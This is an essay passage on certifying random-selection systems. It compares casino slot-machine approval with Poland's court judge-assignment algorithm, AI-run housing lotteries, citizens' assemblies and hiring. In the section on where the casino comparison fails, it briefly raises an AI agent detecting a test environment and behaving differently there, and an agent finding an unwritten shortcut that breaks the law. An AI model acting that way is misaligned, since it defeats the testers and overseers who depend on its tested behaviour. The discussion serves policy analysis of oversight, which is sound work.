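For each case, the program forms a pool of the judges with the lightest recorded workloads and uses a hardware random number generator to pick one, according to Informatyk Zakładowy's *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej* (2021), a copy of the published algorithm. If a court division has ten judges and the pool size is three, seven judges have no chance of getting that case.

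The program then adds the cost of the case to the chosen judge's workload. Poland's state audit office, NIK, describes the calculation, which amounts to:

cost = 252 / (252 − M) × 1 / E

252 is the number of working days in a year, M is the number of days the judge was absent with permission, and E is the share of a normal caseload the judge should receive. For a judge with 63 days of absence and half a normal caseload, each case counts as 252/189 × 2, or about 2.67 cases. The judge therefore leaves the pool sooner and gets fewer cases.

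Several errors distorted these calculations in 2018. For seven weeks that autumn, the program could count a single case sent to a substitute judge as dozens of cases, or even more than 100. The draw then passed over that judge until the others had received a similar number. A laboratory that tested only the hardware RNG would have missed the fault, which was in the mapping.

Court staff also made mistakes. They enter absences and caseloads by hand, and some misused functions for adjusting a judge's workload or excluding a judge from the draw. NIK blamed poor testing and training, among other things. The ministry had no standard test scenarios until November 2018, and the system ran for almost a year and a half before anyone completed full security tests. The minister formally approved the project ten months after courts had started using it, whereas a slot machine in Nevada normally needs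 a certificate and approval before it can be used.

### The fight over the Polish algorithm

The media reported that the system had repeatedly assigned the same judge to politically sensitive cases about one person. That could happen by chance. If ten judges were equally likely to get each case, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that the same judge got all three of a person's cases. Without records of the draws, outsiders could not tell whether the assignments had been manipulated.

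A Polish charity, the Moje Państwo Foundation, asked the ministry how the system for randomly assigning judges worked. The ministry refused, and the foundation lost its first court case. A Warsaw court took a similar view of the source code, ruling that professional bodies, not society, should check such tools, according to Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. Casino regulators also keep source code from the public, but they have a laboratory read it, and Poland at first had no equivalent outside review.

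In April 2021, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information. The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams, as Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) explains. An engineer who reviewed them for the foundation said they were clear enough for someone to write a similar program. But he argued that people could trust the system only if the ministry also published the judges' data and the source of the random numbers. Otherwise, someone could secretly change the program or repeat a draw until they got the judge they wanted. He suggested the day's national lottery numbers as one possible public source.

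People affected by a draw can still find it hard to get the data. In Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie's *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (2026), a defendant asked for the figures behind the choice of judge in his appeal. The court agreed that such figures are generally public information, but ruled that he could not use the freedom of information law to obtain them for his own case and would have to look in the court file instead.

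A Polish court has also brought the dispute to the European Union's Court of Justice, asking whether a judge is lawfully assigned if a government minister's system chose them and nobody can check its source code, according to EUR-Lex.

In October 2025, Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek defended a change to the system. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) reported that he said, citing IT specialists, that one person in the ministry had been able to determine who got which case. In cases with three judges, the system now has to draw only the lead judge. The court's president can have the other two chosen by a fixed public rule, such as alphabetical order as cases arrive.

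In Brussels Signal's *In Tusk's Poland, justice isn't blind* (2025), the former official who oversaw the system's launch objected that court presidents could now hand-pick panels for political cases. A fixed order of judges makes hand-picking harder if officials follow it. But the order is predictable, so someone who knew which judges were next could try to time a filing to get the ones they wanted. The Polish Ministry of Justice says in *Reforma w toku* that there have been almost no complaints and that large courts work faster. Few complaints would be weak evidence of fairness, since the people in a case seldom see how the court chose the panel.

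Nearly eight years after the launch, the ministry also ordered a security audit that included the source code. Mazur (2025), a deputy justice minister, told parliament that the audit would finish on 10 January 2026. He listed nine faults found since December 2023 and said that none was critical, unlike the serious errors of the first year. One fault could have let staff reduce a three-judge panel to one judge by following a particular series of steps. The contractor found it in testing, and the ministry knew of no court where this had happened.

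Mazur also said that the ministry could not fully automate the system, so court staff would still have to enter some of the data. A housing lottery would also rely on manual entries if officials could correct applications or exclude people. The city should log each change with the reason and the name of the person responsible, and publish the number of exclusions before the draw. If 300 people were removed from the list in the last hour, an auditor could ask why before anyone won a flat.

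## Where the comparison with casinos fails

The video game, visa and court systems each used only a few casino controls, but some writers have treated casino oversight as a model for checking software in general. The idea gained attention after the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, which involved diesel cars that could detect an emissions test and polluted less until it was over.

Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that regulators should inspect tamper-resistant logs of what such software does. mathbabe's *Interrogating algorithms* (2015) reports her point that this is possible because casino slot machines are already inspected regularly. Electronic Design's *Could Volkswagen's problems presage the 'Internet of Cheating Things'?* reports that she also compared software oversight to building codes. Her example was a 1999 earthquake in Turkey that killed 17,000 people but left some buildings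 standing.

In *Demon-Haunted World*, Doctorow (2017) was less confident in the casino model because a slot machine could detect that it was near a testing laboratory, run fair games there and run rigged ones everywhere else. In Stanford CIS's *Volkswagen isn’t the first company to use software to break the law*, the cyberlaw expert Ryan Calo also named slot machines among the devices that might evade inspection.

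Casino checks are better than Doctorow's worry suggests, because a laboratory reading a slot machine's source code could find code that detects the machine's location. The worry applies more strongly to AI agents, because a laboratory could not find such a check by reading a model's weights.

### Actions that nobody listed

A slot machine with three virtual reels of 20 stops has 8,000 combinations, and a tester can list the prize for every one. Nobody could list every reply an AI agent might give. If a language model chooses from 100,000 tokens at each step, it can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens. An agent with access to email or a database can turn many of those replies into actions.

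Kroll and colleagues point out that testing cannot show for certain what a program will do in untested situations. This is true of slot machines too, but their programs are small and fixed enough for a reviewer to analyse. Calo also warned that a device might break the law without its engineers intending it to. Someone at Volkswagen had to write the code that cheated on emissions tests, but an AI agent might find a shortcut that nobody wrote. A reviewer looking for a dishonest programmer's work would miss it.

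Malta's technology regulator, the MDIA, has a procedure for AI that resembles casino certification. According to *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an auditor reviews a system's code to check that it does what the developer claims in a "blueprint". The developer needs another audit after every material change, and a renewal every two years. But Kroll and colleagues note that the source code of a machine learning system shows how it learns, not the rule it has learned from the data. Such an audit could confirm that a housing agent sends each application to a particular model, but it could not show how the model will judge the application.

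The best response is to limit what the agent can do, since nobody can list everything it might write. Suppose the agent can only recommend accepting an application, recommend rejecting it, or start the draw, and the surrounding software ignores everything else. The model can still write 10⁵⁰⁰ different replies, but they can have only three effects. A laboratory could then look for invariants, facts that hold whatever the agent writes, such as the selection tool never drawing twice from the same list. Kroll and colleagues recommend designing programs from the start so that reviewers can establish such facts.

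Separating the draw in this way removes most of the objection, but the agent's recommendations could still be wrong, and its possible answers to applicants' questions still could not all be listed. A city that needs firmer guarantees about recommendations or answers can assign those tasks to people or simpler software. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point when they call the use of a system nobody can interpret a design decision.

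### Disputes about which odds are right

Testers can check some casino machines against known odds. If a machine imitates a live game such as poker, the Nevada Gaming Commission requires each card to appear as often as it would from a real deck, unless the difference is disclosed. The designer of an ordinary slot machine has more freedom to set the odds, but nobody argues that one symbol deserves to appear more often than another.

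People do argue about who deserves a flat. Suppose 1,000 of the city's 5,000 applicants live in overcrowded homes. The city could divide its 200 flats in several ways:

| Rule | Chance for an overcrowded family | Chance for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 4% | 4% |
| Double weight for overcrowded families | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| 100 flats for overcrowded families, 100 for the rest | 10% | 2.5% |
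| Only overcrowded families may enter | 20% | 0% |

A selection tool could carry out any of these rules perfectly and pass every test, so testing cannot settle which rule is right.

Casino regulators do make some value judgements. Before approving a new machine, Nevada's regulators must consider whether approval is consistent with the state's public policy. They also ban themes that are based on products mainly for people under 21 or that portray people offensively because of their race or religion. But these judgements are about which machines the public may play, and regulators never have to decide which player should win.

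Certification can still help in the dispute by forcing the city to state its odds. Laws are often vague, sometimes deliberately, but a program needs exact rules. If the council promises "priority" to overcrowded families, someone must turn that word into a number. Without certification, a programmer or the AI agent might choose it. A laboratory could refuse to test the lottery until elected officials had approved the weights and entry rules, so that residents could challenge them before the draw.

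### People who cannot walk away

A gambler who distrusts a machine can play another one or go home, but a family that needs a flat may have no alternative to the city's lottery. Some lotteries are compulsory, such as the 1969 draft lottery in the United States, which Kroll and colleagues mention. It selected men for military service by their birthdays and turned out to favour some months over others.

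Errors also affect the two groups differently. Suppose a fault in a slot machine with an RTP of 92.4 percent cancels 1 percent of its payouts at random. Someone who wagers $1,000 in small bets would lose about $9 more on average. If a fault removed 1 percent of the housing applicants, 50 people would lose their whole chance of a flat and might have to wait a year for another.

Nevada can take some risks because players can choose not to play. Its New Innovation Beta trials can last 270 days, with only a notice to warn players that the machine is unfinished. A city could not reasonably treat a similar notice to applicants as consent. It could instead run a new agent on copies of old applications and compare the agent's recommendations with the officials' decisions, without affecting anyone's chances.

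Gamblers have more choice than housing applicants, although people with a gambling addiction may find it very hard to stop. Having a choice also doesn't help gamblers detect a rigged machine. *Gaming Regulation and Mathematics* (2002) argues that usually only the government can get the information needed to ensure that games are fair. Housing applicants depend on an outside inspector for the same reason. Their lack of choice is therefore a reason for stricter rules than casinos have, such as a right to human review of every rejection before the draw.

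### Fair machines that harm their users

Protecting players is only one purpose of gaming law. Nevada Legislature's *NRS 463.0129* declares the gambling industry "vitally important" to the state's economy and bases strict regulation on the industry's need for public confidence. It also aims to protect public health, safety and morals, and to foster the "stability and success of gaming". Nevada Legislature's *NRS 463B.050* states that closing a casino may cause unnecessary hardship to its employees, creditors and investors. Nevada also taxes casinos' gambling revenue, so the state collects more when players lose more.

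These purposes give Nevada a strong reason to stop rigged games but a weaker one to limit losses on honest games. Someone who plays 600 spins an hour at $1 each, on a machine with an RTP of 92.4 percent, loses about $46 an hour on average. At the legal minimum of 75 percent, the average loss would be $150 an hour. Both machines could have a perfect RNG and accurately displayed rules.

Under Nevada's regulations, approval of a gaming device "does not constitute certification of the device's safety". The regulations do not define safety, and the sentence may be mainly about physical hazards such as electric shocks. Even so, a player cannot take approval as a promise that a machine is harmless.

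Harrigan argued that machines can comply with the rules and still contribute to problem gambling. In Harrigan's account, frequent near misses might frustrate players into continuing or give them an illusion of control. At the 1989 hearings, a Nevada commissioner named Lewis acknowledged that nearly every machine in the state's casinos used near misses in some form, and hoped the regulators would not "tinker with that". Harrigan inferred the harm from psychological research and did not measure it in people who played these machines. Later experiments also cast doubt on whether near misses prolong play, so the evidence of harm is suggestive at best.

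The concern about design goes beyond near misses. In *Regulatory Measures and Consumer Protection in Electronic Gambling*, Nguyen argues that the industry uses persuasive screens and apps to exploit psychological vulnerabilities. AI tools meant to reduce the harm often fail to account for context, and nobody is properly accountable for them. Nguyen therefore wants enforceable rules as well.

Companion chatbots could create a similar problem. An app might give random rewards at exactly the published odds and still keep lonely people online all night. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes regulating companion bots by their effects on health, whatever their makers intended, and requiring approval before they go on sale. It argues that the market will not solve the problem, because a company that makes its product less addictive loses users to competitors.

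Casino methods can address some of these harms if lawmakers ask regulators to use them. Britain already uses licences and technical standards to slow down online slots and ban celebrations of false wins, and neither measure concerns the odds. A law on housing agents should make protecting applicants' interests an explicit purpose of oversight. The regulator could then act against an agent that ran a fair draw but demanded needless documents or pressed people to keep reapplying.

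### A market anyone can enter

Nevada's licences and approvals keep machines unknown to the regulator out of casinos, but no similar system controls where AI models are used. A landlord with ten flats could already ask a general chatbot to choose the tenants, and no regulator would know. If the landlord had downloaded the model, its developer would not know either.

Governments could try to close the market by approving powerful models before anyone may use them. *Certified Safe* (2024) warns that applicants may falsify test results to get this approval. It gives the example of Boeing, which in 2014 persuaded the US aviation regulator to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX and hid what it knew about unsafe systems. A regulator could reduce this risk by running its own private tests. But even a reliable approval would not show whether the landlord's draw was fair, because the same model can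 call an RNG or make up ten names.

Regulating the draw would be more practical. Anyone can buy dice, but a casino in Nevada needs a licence to run a dice game. A law could likewise require public bodies that allocate homes or school places by lottery to use a certified selection tool, whichever AI model they use for the rest of the work. These bodies are easy to identify, and an uncertified model would do little damage to the draw if it could not influence the tool. A landlord with ten flats would remain outside the system unless the law also covered private lettings, just as illegal poker games escape casino inspections.

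### Which uses of AI fit the casino model

The casino model works best when the random step can run separately from the agent and people have agreed on the odds beforehand. Writers have disagreed about how simple the random step needs to be. In an essay for the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, Stanley warned that the worst problems come when people wrongly think a device is dumb. A reply on the Technology Liberation Front blog objected that a physical coin can be biased and a programmed coin can be fair.

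The reply is correct, and it explains why even a simple tool needs testing. But Stanley's concern is still a reason to keep the AI model out of the draw, because a model that reads names can favour particular people. A biased coin can't do this, since it favours the same side whoever is playing.

Choosing committee members at random from a list of volunteers fits the casino model well. The IETF, which develops internet standards, uses public numbers such as lottery results to choose volunteers for its nominating committee, according to the blog Educated Guesswork. An AI agent could collect the names and start such a draw, and a laboratory could certify the selection program. The city's simple housing draw would also fit once officials had approved the list and the odds.

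The casino comparison only partly fits the selection of citizens' assemblies, which are groups of randomly chosen people who discuss a public issue and make recommendations. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* proposes having an algorithm prepare a set of possible assemblies and a simple lottery then choose one of them in public. Its experiments on real cases suggest that the method is fair and transparent. If the set contains 1,000 assemblies, someone who appears in 60 of them has a 6 percent chance of serving, and someone who appears in 20 has a 2 percent chance.

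If an AI agent prepared the 1,000 assemblies, a casino laboratory could certify that each was equally likely to win the lottery. It could not decide whether one person should have three times another's chance of being selected. The organiser could publish the assemblies before the lottery, perhaps with code numbers instead of names, so that people could count how many they were in and object if they were in none.

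Casino oversight is a poor model for certifying an agent that reads 300 job applications and invites the ten best people to interviews. The agent makes no deliberate random choice, and no applicant has a definite probability of success that a laboratory could check. Repeating the task might produce a different list, but nobody designed that variation to be fair. This agent needs tests of its judgement and of whether it discriminates.

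*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) supports adding randomness to such decisions, partly because many organisations may otherwise use similar models and reject the same people. If ten employers each had an independent 20 percent chance of inviting an applicant, that person would have an 89 percent chance of at least one interview. If all ten used the same model and it always ranked them too low for an interview, the chance would be zero.

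An employer could have an AI agent identify every applicant who met the published requirements, then use a separate tool to draw ten at random for interviews. If 60 people qualified, each would have a 1 in 6 chance of an interview. A laboratory could certify the drawing tool, but someone would still have to check how the agent chose the 60. An employer who believed the agent could reliably tell the best applicant from the sixtieth would probably refuse to leave the choice to chance.
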